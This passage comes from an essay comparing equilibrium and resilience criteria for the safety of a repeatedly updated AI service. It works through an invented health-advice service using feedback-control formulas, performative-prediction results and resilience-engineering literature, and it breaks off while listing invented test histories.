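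In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a stricter definition of stability. An equilibrium is stable in his sense if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, provided the system starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also eventually returns to it. A frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves it swinging forever. Similarly, a harm rate that moves to 1.1 after a bad update and stays there doesn't return to its earlier level, and the next bad update would start from 1.1. An equilibrium criterion therefore needs something like asymptotic stability. This wouldn't guarantee safety, because a rate of 5.0 per 1,000 could also be asymptotically stable.

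### Safety as a balance that people maintain

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the engineer Nancy Leveson based her account of accidents on systems theory. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her description of systems as connected components kept in "dynamic equilibrium" by feedback loops of information and control. On this view, safety depends on continual adjustment, and a safe design can become unsafe if the adjustment stops.

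In the health-advice service, a nurse's reports supply the information, and staff act on them by changing prompts, filters or the model. The loop can fail even if everybody does their job. If the reports arrive after two more updates, for example, staff may correct a fault that no longer exists and create a new one.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) credits this systems approach with significantly reducing accident rates, particularly in aviation, and proposes it for healthcare. Aviation has also benefited from better engines, training and weather forecasts, so its record is only partial evidence for the approach.

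The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why organisations need such control all the time. Workers look for ways to save effort, and managers push them to save money. Everyday conditions also make people vary how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Together, these tend to move an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Extra layers of protection can hide this movement, because when one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident and nobody notices the failure.

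Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, schedule and docking had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. Similarly, one team at the health-advice service might shorten the warnings while another loosens a filter and a clinic has its nurse read fewer answers.

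Rasmussen drew partly on court reports of disasters, which can't show how many organisations drifted and recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns his account into a computer simulation that reproduces organisations "flirting with the margin" of safety. The simulation is evidence that his explanation is internally consistent, but not that drift is common.

He also doubted two popular remedies, because safety campaigns work only while they continue and a wider safety margin may disappear as people adapt to it. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an AI developer, this would mean showing every team, including those whose own change looks harmless, how close the current version is to the hard limit.

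### A rule with numbers

Let $d(t)$ be the difference between the harm rate of version $t$ and the reference rate, in harmful answers per 1,000. A simple model of the next version is

$$d(t+1) = a\,d(t) + b + w(t)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the deviation left after correction, $b$ is a steady push in one direction, and $w(t)$ is noise that averages zero and is independent from one update to the next. If staff undo half of each deviation, $a = 0.5$. Rasmussen describes pressure to save money and effort, which would be a positive $b$, and everyday variation, which would be $w(t)$.

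Without noise, the deviation comes to rest where $d = ad + b$, which gives $d = b/(1-a)$. It approaches this value from any starting point only if $a$ is between −1 and 1. A negative $a$ means staff overcorrect, so the rate swings from one side of its resting point to the other.

With noise, the rate keeps fluctuating, but its spread (standard deviation) around the resting point approaches $\sigma/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each update. Without correction ($a = 1$), the spread after $t$ updates is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, which keeps growing. The table below gives results for the health-advice service, with a reference rate of 1.0 and noise of 0.1 per update.

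| Share left, $a$ | Push, $b$ | Where the rate settles | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nowhere | 0.35 after 12 updates, and growing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | About 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | About 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | About 0.23 |

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the uncorrected service with no push has about a 7% chance of exceeding the hard limit of 1.5 at its twelfth version. Correcting half of each deviation reduces that chance to less than 1 in 100,000.

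The last row shows a case that is stable but unacceptable. Ignoring noise, the rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1, then 1.19, then 1.27, and passes 1.5 at the seventh update on its way to 2.0. The rises get smaller, so a reviewer who checked only that the rate was levelling off would be reassured. With this push, staff would have to undo at least 20% of each deviation to keep the resting point at or below 1.5, and at least 40% to keep it two standard deviations below 1.5.

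A usable criterion must therefore state the reference level, how far from it the rate may settle, how quickly a deviation must shrink, and a hard limit. For example, the developer might require that the rate settle within 0.2 of a reference level of 1.0, that any deviation halve within two updates, and that every version stay under 1.5. The service in the last row fails all three requirements because it takes almost seven updates to halve a deviation.

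Measurement error makes this harder. Even if staff read all 83,000 or so answers in a month, the estimated rate would have a random error of about 0.11 per 1,000. If a nurse reads one answer in ten, the error is about 0.35. Staff who then tried to correct each measured deviation in full would mostly be responding to random error, and the spread would be about 0.36, no better than after a year without corrections. Correcting half of each deviation would reduce the spread to 0.23. Tests on a large, fixed set of questions can give better estimates, though they may miss changes in what users ask.

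### When the model shapes its own training data

Retraining can create a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains the model on the resulting data, the model learns partly from the effects of its earlier predictions.

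Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, or error, on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks the model that does best on data from the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that it helped to produce returns the same model. It is then the best model for that data.

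Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere. Its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$. The sensitivity of the data to changes in the model, $\varepsilon$, must be below $\gamma/\beta$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which plays the same role as $a$ in the deviation formula.

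If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0.

Large AI models generally don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a network's predictions rather than on its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives performative stability from low regret, which means doing nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. This result is unconditional, so it holds even when the feedback is strong.

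The most relevant result for a risk criterion is that the stable model need not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, and the influence parameter is 0.2. The stable model predicts 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% overestimates the chance of heads, which is then 77%, but it has a slightly lower loss because its higher prediction makes the coin more predictable. The gap between the two models is small if the influence is weak.

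Neither model is necessarily best for the people affected. A bank might reduce its loss by making defaults more predictable, which doesn't help the borrowers. In the health-advice service, parents who get poor answers about their children might stop asking. Later versions would have less data on children and could answer questions about them even worse, yet do well on the questions people still ask. The developer could detect this by testing every version on a set of questions with a fixed share about children, regardless of who is using the service.

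*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a simpler case in which the feedback can be strong. Suppose a video's quality would make people watch for $s$ minutes, and each minute of predicted watch time adds another $k$ minutes because the platform shows the video more prominently. Retraining then updates the prediction $f_t$ to $f_{t+1} = s + k f_t$, which has the same form as the deviation formula without noise. If $k$ is between −1 and 1, the prediction settles at $s/(1-k)$. With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.9$, it settles at ten minutes. This prediction is accurate, but only because the platform has multiplied the effect of quality by ten. If $k = 1$, there is no stable point and the prediction grows with every round.

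Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining settle even if $k$ is well above 1, though the penalty changes where the predictions settle. The feedback may also differ between kinds of input, and if it does, retraining magnifies quality more for some than for others.

Language models can have a similar loop when developers train them on text from earlier models. In Hardt's idealised version, if 10% of each round's training data is fresh and high-quality, the gap between the model and that fresh data shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 28% of it after twelve rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds new data in the same proportions, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already been run. With no fresh data, the gap never shrinks. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, and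 the model can only become as safe as the fresh data.

Hardt shows that, with the same mathematics, three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback and the resting point. If the health-advice service's rate goes from 1.00 to 1.10 to 1.19, the second rise is 0.9 times the first, so $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and the rate is approaching 2.0. The developer could know this five updates before the rate passes the hard limit.

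The calculation works only without noise and in a constant environment. With noise of 0.1 per update, the developer can learn almost nothing from three versions. Even a year of perfectly measured monthly rates would leave a standard error of roughly 0.25 in the estimate of $a$, which is too large to tell good correction from weak correction with confidence. The developer could learn more from rehearsals, by planting a known fault in a test copy of the service and timing how long staff take to find and fix it.

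### A steady rate can be a bad one

A rate that settles at 2.0 per 1,000 is the simplest example of a harmful equilibrium, and a hard limit would rule it out. Keeping the rate at the right level can also cause harm elsewhere, which is harder to prevent.

Holling's 1996 paper gives several examples from the management of nature. Wild herds in eastern and southern Africa used to graze grasslands heavily and then move on, which preserved a mix of fast-growing grasses and tougher ones that survive drought. When ranchers constantly kept a moderate number of cattle there, the fast-growing grasses took over. Production rose at first, but the land could no longer withstand drought and could suddenly turn to shrubs. In eastern Canada, spraying against the spruce budworm, an insect that strips trees, protected the timber supply for a while and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills. But the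 spraying also left larger areas of forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak.

The developer of the health-advice service could make a similar mistake by tightening the refusal filter whenever the rate rises above 1.0. The rate would stay steady while more people got no answer, and the model behind the filter might get worse without anyone noticing. If the filter then failed, the rate could jump much further than it would have at release.

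Tight control doesn't always end badly. Holling's own counterexample is body temperature, which birds and mammals keep within a narrow range, close to a level that would kill them. They use five overlapping mechanisms, including evaporation and generating heat, and none of them is especially efficient. But Holling found that warm-blooded animals survive a narrower range of internal temperatures, about 20°C, compared with 40°C for cold-blooded land animals.

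These cases give the developer a reason to use several different controls and to track refusals, the unfiltered model's error rate and results for separate groups of users alongside the main rate. But AI services differ from grasslands, and the cases can't show how often the same thing happens to software.

### When the world moves

Another reason for doubt, from Holling's 1973 paper, is that constancy is a sensible aim mainly for a device that does specific tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions. It is less useful for a system that keeps facing unexpected conditions and may never be near equilibrium. A dose calculator fits the first description fairly well, but a service that answers any health question is closer to the second. If a new disease appears, the service might be unable to meet a rate of 1.0 per 1,000 for a while, yet might still be more valuable than before.

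A system can lose the effects of old mistakes even if it never reaches a stable point. Hardt proves this for retraining in a changing environment, as long as the feedback stays weak enough. Two models with different starting points become more alike over time because both follow the environment. The models settle into a repeating pattern if conditions repeat, as with a yearly flu season, but there may be no single stable point if conditions change arbitrarily.

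The health-advice service could therefore have a different reference rate for winter, or compare each new version with the release version on the same current questions. Suppose a bad update adds 2.0 per 1,000 to the rate. If staff undo half of the remaining increase at each update, only about 0.13 per 1,000 of it is left after four updates, whatever the season. But if the rate would otherwise have been 1.0, the service would run at 3.0 in the first month and 2.0 in the second, well over its hard limit, so gradual correction would not justify keeping that version in use.

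The developer should decide in advance how the reference will move. If it becomes the rate of the latest version each time, a series of small declines in safety can each pass, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. A hard limit that doesn't move with the reference would at least stop the decline eventually.

### More than one resting point

The deviation formula has at most one resting point, but real systems can have several. Holling calls a system locally stable if it returns to a resting point only from within a certain region, which he names the domain of attraction. In his Great Lakes example, intensive fishing produced large catches for a long time, until populations of lake sturgeon, herring and whitefish collapsed. When fishing eased, none showed signs of returning to its earlier level, though he notes that this was expected for the slow-growing sturgeon.

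The same could happen to a service whose correction depends on users' trust. Suppose staff undo half of each deviation while the rate is no higher than 2.0 per 1,000. Above that, users and clinics stop reporting errors, and staff undo only 5%. With a steady push of 0.1, the rate settles at 1.2 under the stronger correction and 3.0 under the weaker one. If a bad update raises the rate to 1.9, it will fall back to 1.2, but if one raises it to 2.2, it will continue up to 3.0 even with no further bad updates. Staff could not detect this danger from a record of recovery from small errors, even over years.

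A hard limit of 1.5 helps here if staff intervene as soon as a version exceeds it, rather than waiting for the usual corrections. But nobody knows in advance where the dangerous boundary lies. The developer could look for it by rehearsing both large and small failures, including some in which reports stop arriving.

### Equilibrium fluctuation

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise a more general objection to relying on a balance between danger and protection. They argue that safety measures can backfire if they only postpone a failure until AI is more powerful, just as chalk lets a climber who is bound to fall do so from higher up. One reply is that more powerful AI could also help people develop better safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that even if the capacities for safety and harm stay evenly matched as they grow, their relative strength will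 fluctuate at random, and a brief imbalance could be disastrous. They call this "equilibrium fluctuation" and add that any stable balance will break given enough time.

This is correct when nothing corrects deviations. With $a = 1$ and random noise, the deviation will eventually cross any limit. If correction removes half of each deviation and the noise is normal, a crossing is still certain eventually. But for the health-advice service with no steady push, a version would exceed 1.5 only about once in 130,000 updates, or 11,000 years of monthly updates. If no update could move the rate by more than 0.2, the deviation could never exceed 0.4, so the rate would never cross the limit. Large errors are more likely in real updates than under normal noise, and one bad release could break the limit at any time. The size of the largest possible error therefore matters more than how long the updates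 continue.

Growing stakes make the objection stronger. If the noise grew by 5% with each update, the chance that a version was over the limit would reach about 9% after two years, even if half of each deviation were corrected. Safety would then have to improve as well, and in principle it could improve fast enough. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 1% in the first year and halved every year afterwards, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%.

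Cappelen and colleagues think such improvement is unlikely, because safety depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. They may be right, but those claims need their own evidence, because random fluctuation alone doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

Their objection is strongest for harms that cannot be corrected. They define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The deviation formula assumes that there will always be another update to correct errors, which is reasonable for a service whose errors are mostly limited and frequent enough to count. After a catastrophe, returning to the reference level would do little to make up for the harm. The developer would need a hard limit on the chance that any version causes a catastrophe, and a limit on the cumulative chance across the series.

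## Absorbing and recovering from bad updates: resilience criteria

Testing will not catch every bad update, so a developer also needs a plan for the ones that reach users. A resilience criterion limits the damage done before staff fix the problem. It can allow the service to end up different from how it began, as long as it still does its job safely.

### How much a system can take

A system can have high ecological resilience, in Holling's sense, without being stable. It can fluctuate widely without shifting to another regime, a different way of working that tends to sustain itself. In his 1973 paper, Holling described Canadian forests where budworm outbreaks periodically kill most of the mature fir. Tree and insect numbers swing widely, but the outbreaks also stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the same kind of forest keeps growing back.

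In the earlier example of a health-advice service with two resting points, the rate rests at 1.2 harmful answers per 1,000 while clinics report errors, but they stop reporting if it goes above 2.0. The service can therefore absorb a sudden rise of up to 0.8. If clinics got busier and would stop reporting at 1.6, the rate would still rest at 1.2, but the service could absorb a rise of only 0.4. A developer who watched only the rate would not notice that the service's resilience had halved.

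A bad regime can be resilient too. In this example, the rate in the worse regime settles at 3.0 and must fall by 1.0 before people start reporting errors again, so this regime withstands a larger disturbance than the good one. In the International Risk Governance Center's *Resource guide on resilience (vol. 2)* (2018), the ecologist Levin similarly warns that building resilience may prolong an undesirable state. The developer therefore has to specify what it wants to preserve, for example a service in which people report errors and staff correct them.

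### Four meanings of resilience

Engineers use the word "resilience" in several ways. David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, distinguished four in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). Each meaning would require something different from a developer that updates a model.

| Concept | Meaning | What the health-advice developer would need |
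|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | A working copy of the last good version, and someone on duty who may restore it |
| Robustness | Withstanding a known range of disturbances | Tests and filters that stop expected faults from reaching users |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope when an event goes beyond that range | Spare staff, authority to switch off part of the service, and nurses who can take over urgent questions |
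| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt as conditions change over the years | A second supplier, regular revision of the tests, and staff who still understand the system |

Rebound is a return to equilibrium. A developer that only requires the old version to be restored within three days has set an equilibrium criterion with a deadline. This works only if the old version is still available and safe, which it won't be if the supplier has withdrawn the old model or a new disease has made its advice wrong.

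Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system performs well up to some boundary and then collapses. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods gives the example of emergency departments, which bring in new resources and change their priorities to adapt to changing numbers of patients and, in the extreme, to a mass casualty event. The health-advice service might respond to an unfamiliar fault by refusing all questions about doses for a day, which would make it less useful but keep it from giving dangerous answers.

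Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, defined a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance to "continue to perform as required". He argued that an organisation must be able to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. Before an update, the developer would anticipate by asking which answers the new model is likely to get wrong. It would monitor by having nurses read samples and collecting pharmacists' reports, and respond by restoring the old version or limiting the new one. Afterwards, it would learn by finding out why its tests had missed the fault and adding that fault to the tests.

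*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) gives a version of this list with "synchronize" in place of monitoring, meaning to coordinate people in different roles as events unfold. If one team restores the old model while another rewrites the instructions to suit the new one, the service may get worse even if both teams do their jobs well.

### Measuring the harm from one bad update

Part of this can be put into numbers. The extra harm from a bad update is

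$$H = (r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{ref}}) \times n \times T$$

where $r_{\text{bad}}$ is the bad version's rate of harmful answers, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference rate, $n$ is the number of answers a day and $T$ is the number of days until staff withdraw the update.

The health-advice service gives about 2,740 answers a day. If an update raises the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 5 per 1,000, it causes about 11 extra harmful answers a day. The total is about 33 if staff withdraw the update after 3 days and about 330 if they take 30 days.

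The developer can compare these totals with a yearly allowance. A service that ran all year at its hard limit of 1.5 per 1,000 would give 500 more harmful answers than one that stayed at 1.0. An allowance of 500 would cover fifteen such updates a year at 3 days each, but only one at 30 days. The allowance limits the total harm from mistakes. It doesn't permit anyone to knowingly release a version at 5.0, because that version breaks the hard limit from its first day, however quickly staff withdraw it.

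The effects of prevention and recovery multiply. If three of the year's twelve updates are this bad and each stays live for 30 days, they would produce about 990 extra harmful answers. Better testing that stops half of bad updates would reduce the expected total to about 490. Withdrawing each bad update after 3 days would instead reduce it to about 99, and doing both would reduce it to about 49.

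The time until withdrawal includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and restoring the earlier version. Noticing can take the longest. If a nurse reads one answer in ten, the chance that she sees no harmful answer in the first three days at a rate of 5.0 is about 2%. If she reads one in fifty, the chance is about 44%, even if she recognises every harmful answer she reads.

Smaller rises in the rate of harmful answers can do more damage because they take longer to notice. Let $\delta$ be the rise, $r$ the normal rate and $f$ the share of answers that the nurse reads. The rise reaches two standard errors of her measured rate, a rough threshold for noticing it, after about $4r/(f\delta^2)$ answers. By then the update has caused about $4r/(f\delta)$ extra harmful answers, so a rise half as large causes twice as many before she notices it.

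If the nurse reads one answer in ten, a rise from 1.0 to 1.4 takes about three months to reach this threshold and causes 100 extra harmful answers. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 takes a year and causes 200, six times as many as the dramatic failure that staff fixed in three days. A developer that practised only for emergencies would miss this kind of harm.

### Adaptive capacity that the figure leaves out

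The calculation describes one fault of a known size. Adaptive capacity, the resources, skills and authority for dealing with unforeseen problems, also includes what remains for the next one. Woods calls the loss of this reserve saturation, and proposes measuring its risk by comparing the remaining room to manoeuvre with what current and coming events will need.

Suppose two separate faults each add 4 harmful answers per 1,000, and the only team that can fix them needs three days for each. If both faults appear at once, the team fixes one after three days and the other after six. The faults then cause about 99 extra harmful answers, compared with 66 if a second team were available. The developer would not have foreseen the six-day delay from a record of three-day repairs.

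Woods describes three ways adaptation breaks down. An organisation can run out of capacity as problems cascade, its groups can work at cross-purposes, or it can keep using an approach that no longer fits. His example of the last is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Managers under pressure to keep to schedule had discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its safe limits. At the health-advice service, staff might keep restoring old versions because this has always worked, even after the supplier has changed something that affects every version.

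Much of an organisation's capacity is also invisible to its managers. Woods argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that people constantly adapt to fill gaps in formal plans, so smoothly that others overlook the work. A pharmacist who phones the developer about odd answers may be the reason staff notice faults within three days. If her employer cuts the time she has for this, staff might take much longer to notice faults next year, and managers could not foresee this from last year's average.

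Woods's evidence comes mainly from case studies of emergency medicine, space missions, military organisations and web companies, which describe in detail how people cope with surprises. But if researchers call an organisation resilient because it recovered, they can't also use its resilience to explain the recovery. The cases are more useful for deciding what a developer should check than for estimating how much each measure reduces harm.

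### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known general argument for relying on recovery. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Most dangers that people can imagine never happen, so a society that tries to prevent them all wastes resources it could have used against the ones it didn't imagine. It also learns less, because people discover many hazards and remedies through trial and error.

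Whether he recommended resilience depended on how well people can predict a danger and how much they know about preventing it. He favoured anticipation if they can predict it well and know what to do, resilience if they can do neither, and a mixture with more weight on resilience for cases in between. IRGC similarly calls risk-based assessment the gold standard where data are plentiful or threats are simple and well understood, and recommends resilience as a complement elsewhere.

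By these conditions, the health-advice developer should anticipate dosing errors, since it knows they happen and can test for them before every release. It can predict that its supplier will change the model without warning, but not what will go wrong, so it needs more capacity to respond to those changes. However, the conditions don't cover whether anyone could recover from the error. If a danger is both hard to predict and impossible to undo, neither strategy works well, which would be a reason to limit what the system can do.

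### The case for resilience in AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They distinguish changing what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from adapting society to existing capabilities. They argue that the first approach will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people can build powerful models. Safeguards also fail, and restrictions can block useful applications along with harmful ones.

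Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harm, and remedying the harm that follows. If the health-advice service gave wrong doses, a clinic could avoid using it for small children, a pharmacist could catch an error before the patient takes the drug, and a poisons unit could treat a patient who has already taken it. They define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking the results.

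A harmful answer doesn't always injure someone, so the harm calculation depends on how many are caught. If pharmacists catch half of the wrong doses, a bad update does half as much damage. Rolling back the update doesn't help a patient who was given a wrong dose yesterday and will take it tomorrow. To help that patient, the developer needs a record of the affected answers and a way to reach the people who got them.

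*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by Bernardi that accompanies the paper, offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. The fall reflects safer cars, with crumple zones and airbags, as well as social adaptation such as speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving. It also came after decades of rising deaths, and adaptation that slow can't keep up with a system that changes every month.

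Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, want resilience to be the main policy for catastrophic AI risks. They draw on legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who say resilience "does not necessarily try to maintain stability or equilibrium" but preserves a system's core values and functions through change. One reason they favor resilience is that tests before release can miss serious faults. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The failure is also a reason to improve testing, since an independent trial could have found the problem before hospitals relied on the tool.

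Their other main reason is that the leading alternative, which they call nonproliferation, creates single points of failure. Governments would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, and if many services then relied on the same model, one weakness could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A second supplier would let the health-advice service keep running if its usual model went wrong, though staff would then have two models to test.

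Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures by whether each would still help if AI became much more powerful than they expect. Early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government would help either way. Open model releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing such releases cautiously and being ready to change course.

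Much of their argument rests on the prediction that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. Slow adoption does less to limit the damage from a bad update, because once a million people rely on a service, a new version can reach all of them the same day.

There is little direct evidence yet about which measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes resilience as an extra layer of defence for when technical safeguards fail, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claims about the merits of particular measures.

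### Systems that are meant to improve after failures

Some researchers want AI systems to get safer through shocks instead of merely recovering from them. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this property antifragility. Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, define it for a series of updates. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap in performance between the best possible policy and the policy that looks best given the developers' imperfect knowledge at update $t$. In simplified form, the average gap after $T$ updates is

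$$R_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

The system is antifragile if $R_T$ falls as updates continue, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if it rises.

This measure shows whether a service is improving, not whether it is safe. Suppose a service's gap from the best achievable version is 8, 4, 2 and then 1 extra harmful answers per 1,000 over four monthly updates. Its average gap falls every month, so it counts as antifragile. Another service's gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so it counts as fragile. At the health-advice service's volume, the first would cause about 1,250 avoidable harmful answers in those four months and the second about 83. It would therefore be dangerous to replace a hard limit with this measure, though it would be useful to have both.

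Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem they rely on shows that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world makes a disastrous policy look best. This proves that such mistakes are possible, but whether a particular developer will make one depends on what it knows and how it tests.

Their practical proposals are more modest than the name suggests. They want developers to keep conventional safeguards and repeatedly stress-test systems in simulations or on a small scale. They cite projects in which people write questions to fool a model and developers use the results to improve it, but they regard these as partial examples. They say that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is an open problem.

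*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design. A fast model would block familiar threats, a slower one would reason about difficult cases, and a "safety wind tunnel" would keep attacking both to find weaknesses. If the system crossed a red line, a reset-and-recover process would halt it, redefine its safety margin and establish a new verified version to build on.

The paper proves that the system stays safe through every update, assuming that the first version is safe and that some process always turns a safe version into another safe one. The conclusion follows, but the second assumption covers nearly everything a developer would need to demonstrate. If each update had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that every update did so would be about 89% over twelve updates and 55% over sixty.

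Redefining the safety margin after a failure could also become a way of loosening it. This paper and Jin and Lee's are both position papers, which argue for a research direction. A developer could reasonably try their methods in a test copy of its service, but shouldn't count them as evidence that the live service will recover.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The harm calculation counts every seriously harmful answer equally, so it leaves out Murphy and Gardoni's condition that harm be reversible. If 1 in 100 of these answers causes permanent injury, an allowance of 500 a year means accepting that about five people will be permanently injured annually. The developer should set a separate, much lower limit for irreversible harms.

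The same problem arises in larger systems. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage may become permanent if its cause goes unchecked even briefly. Their example is mass job losses leading to social instability that is harder to fix than the job losses would have been. Sun, Wang and colleagues compare AI safety to the immune system but admit that the comparison fails here, because advanced AI "cannot afford irreversible catastrophic errors". Resilience is therefore a good reason to accept updates whose worst likely effects are limited. For other updates, the developer has to keep a bad version from reaching anyone.

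### Who does the adapting

A developer can make its service look resilient by relying on other people's work. If pharmacists catch the extra errors after a bad update, few patients come to harm, but the pharmacists spend time they could have given to someone else. They don't know which 11 of the day's 2,740 answers are the additional harmful ones, so they may have to check far more than 11.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) responds to the objection that talk of resilience makes technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people downstream. It does so by assessing what companies themselves do. It adapts a framework for measuring how well countries could cope with AI risks to examine how a company's deployment of AI agents affects everyone else. A company can increase others' vulnerability by spreading its products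 into essential services. It can also help them cope, for example with monitoring tools and support after a failure, and help them adapt by sharing what it learns.

The method was tried on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show which tools and policies a company offers, but are weak evidence of whether customers could use them in time. For the health-advice service, it would be better to count the errors pharmacists catch as well as those that reach patients, and to record the hours clinics spend checking. The developer could then pay for that work or reduce the need for it.

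One group's resilience can also harm another. In a study included in IRGC's guide, Aldrich, Page-Tan and Fraser found that New Orleans neighbourhoods with strong social ties used them to keep temporary housing out after Hurricane Katrina, which slowed the recovery elsewhere. Similarly, large hospitals with their own pharmacists might cope well with a bad update while people using the service alone at home did not. An average across all users would hide this difference.

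### A licence to take risks

Quick recovery may encourage developers to be careless. Economists call this moral hazard, and several contributors to IRGC's guide worry about it or about overconfidence in recovery. For example, if staff withdrew every bad update within three days, the health-advice developer could release twelve updates a year that each raised the rate to 5.0. Together they would cause about 395 extra harmful answers, which is within the allowance of 500.

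The developer could prevent this by limiting both the number of bad updates it releases and the harm they cause, and by keeping its tests as strict as before when withdrawal gets faster. It should also keep enforcing the hard limit on each version. This would give up some of the flexibility that makes resilience attractive, and some extra risk may be worth taking if updates bring large benefits. But the developer should then argue for that risk openly rather than assume that faster withdrawal justifies it.

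### Capacity that nobody has used yet

A system needs adaptive capacity before a surprise happens, but most of that capacity is visible only during one. Woods argues that the limits of what a system can handle keep moving, and that organisations tend to be overconfident about where those limits are. A developer that has never had a serious failure may have excellent staff or may just have been lucky.

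Rehearsals help developers recover from bad updates. Woods describes web service companies that accept small failures, even during important periods, to learn from them, and that study each one without blaming anyone. When the health-advice developer plants faults in its test copy, it could keep them secret from the staff on duty and vary the conditions, for example by making the last good version or the usual engineer unavailable.

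Even so, a good record is only limited evidence. If staff pass all of 20 rehearsals, the developer can be 95% confident only that they would fail fewer than about 14% of similar ones. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, staff would need to pass about 300 in a row. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

A developer can verify some things directly, such as whether the old version still runs, who has authority to restore it at night and how long the switch takes. It can also set its allowance by assuming a slower withdrawal than it has achieved. If rehearsals take 3 days but the developer plans for 10, a single update at 5.0 uses about 110 of the 500 instead of 33, so fewer such updates fit within the limit. Planning for the longer time leaves some room for a failure that goes worse than any rehearsal, though nobody can say in advance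 whether it is enough.

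## Where the two criteria give different verdicts

An equilibrium criterion and a resilience criterion can disagree because a service can hold its harm rate steady but be unable to recover from a bad update, or recover quickly from every incident while its harm rate slowly climbs. Five invented histories of the health-advice service show where the two criteria disagree and where both fail.

Every history starts at 1.0 seriously harmful answers per 1,000. The equilibrium criterion requires the rate to stay within 0.2 of that level or return there within two updates. The resilience criterion allows 500 extra harmful answers a year. To keep the comparison simple, neither criterion includes the hard limit of 1.5.

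- Slow drift: the rate rises by 3% with each monthly update and reaches about 1.43 after a year, without any incident.
- Quick withdrawal: one update raises the rate to 5.0, and staff withdraw it after three days.
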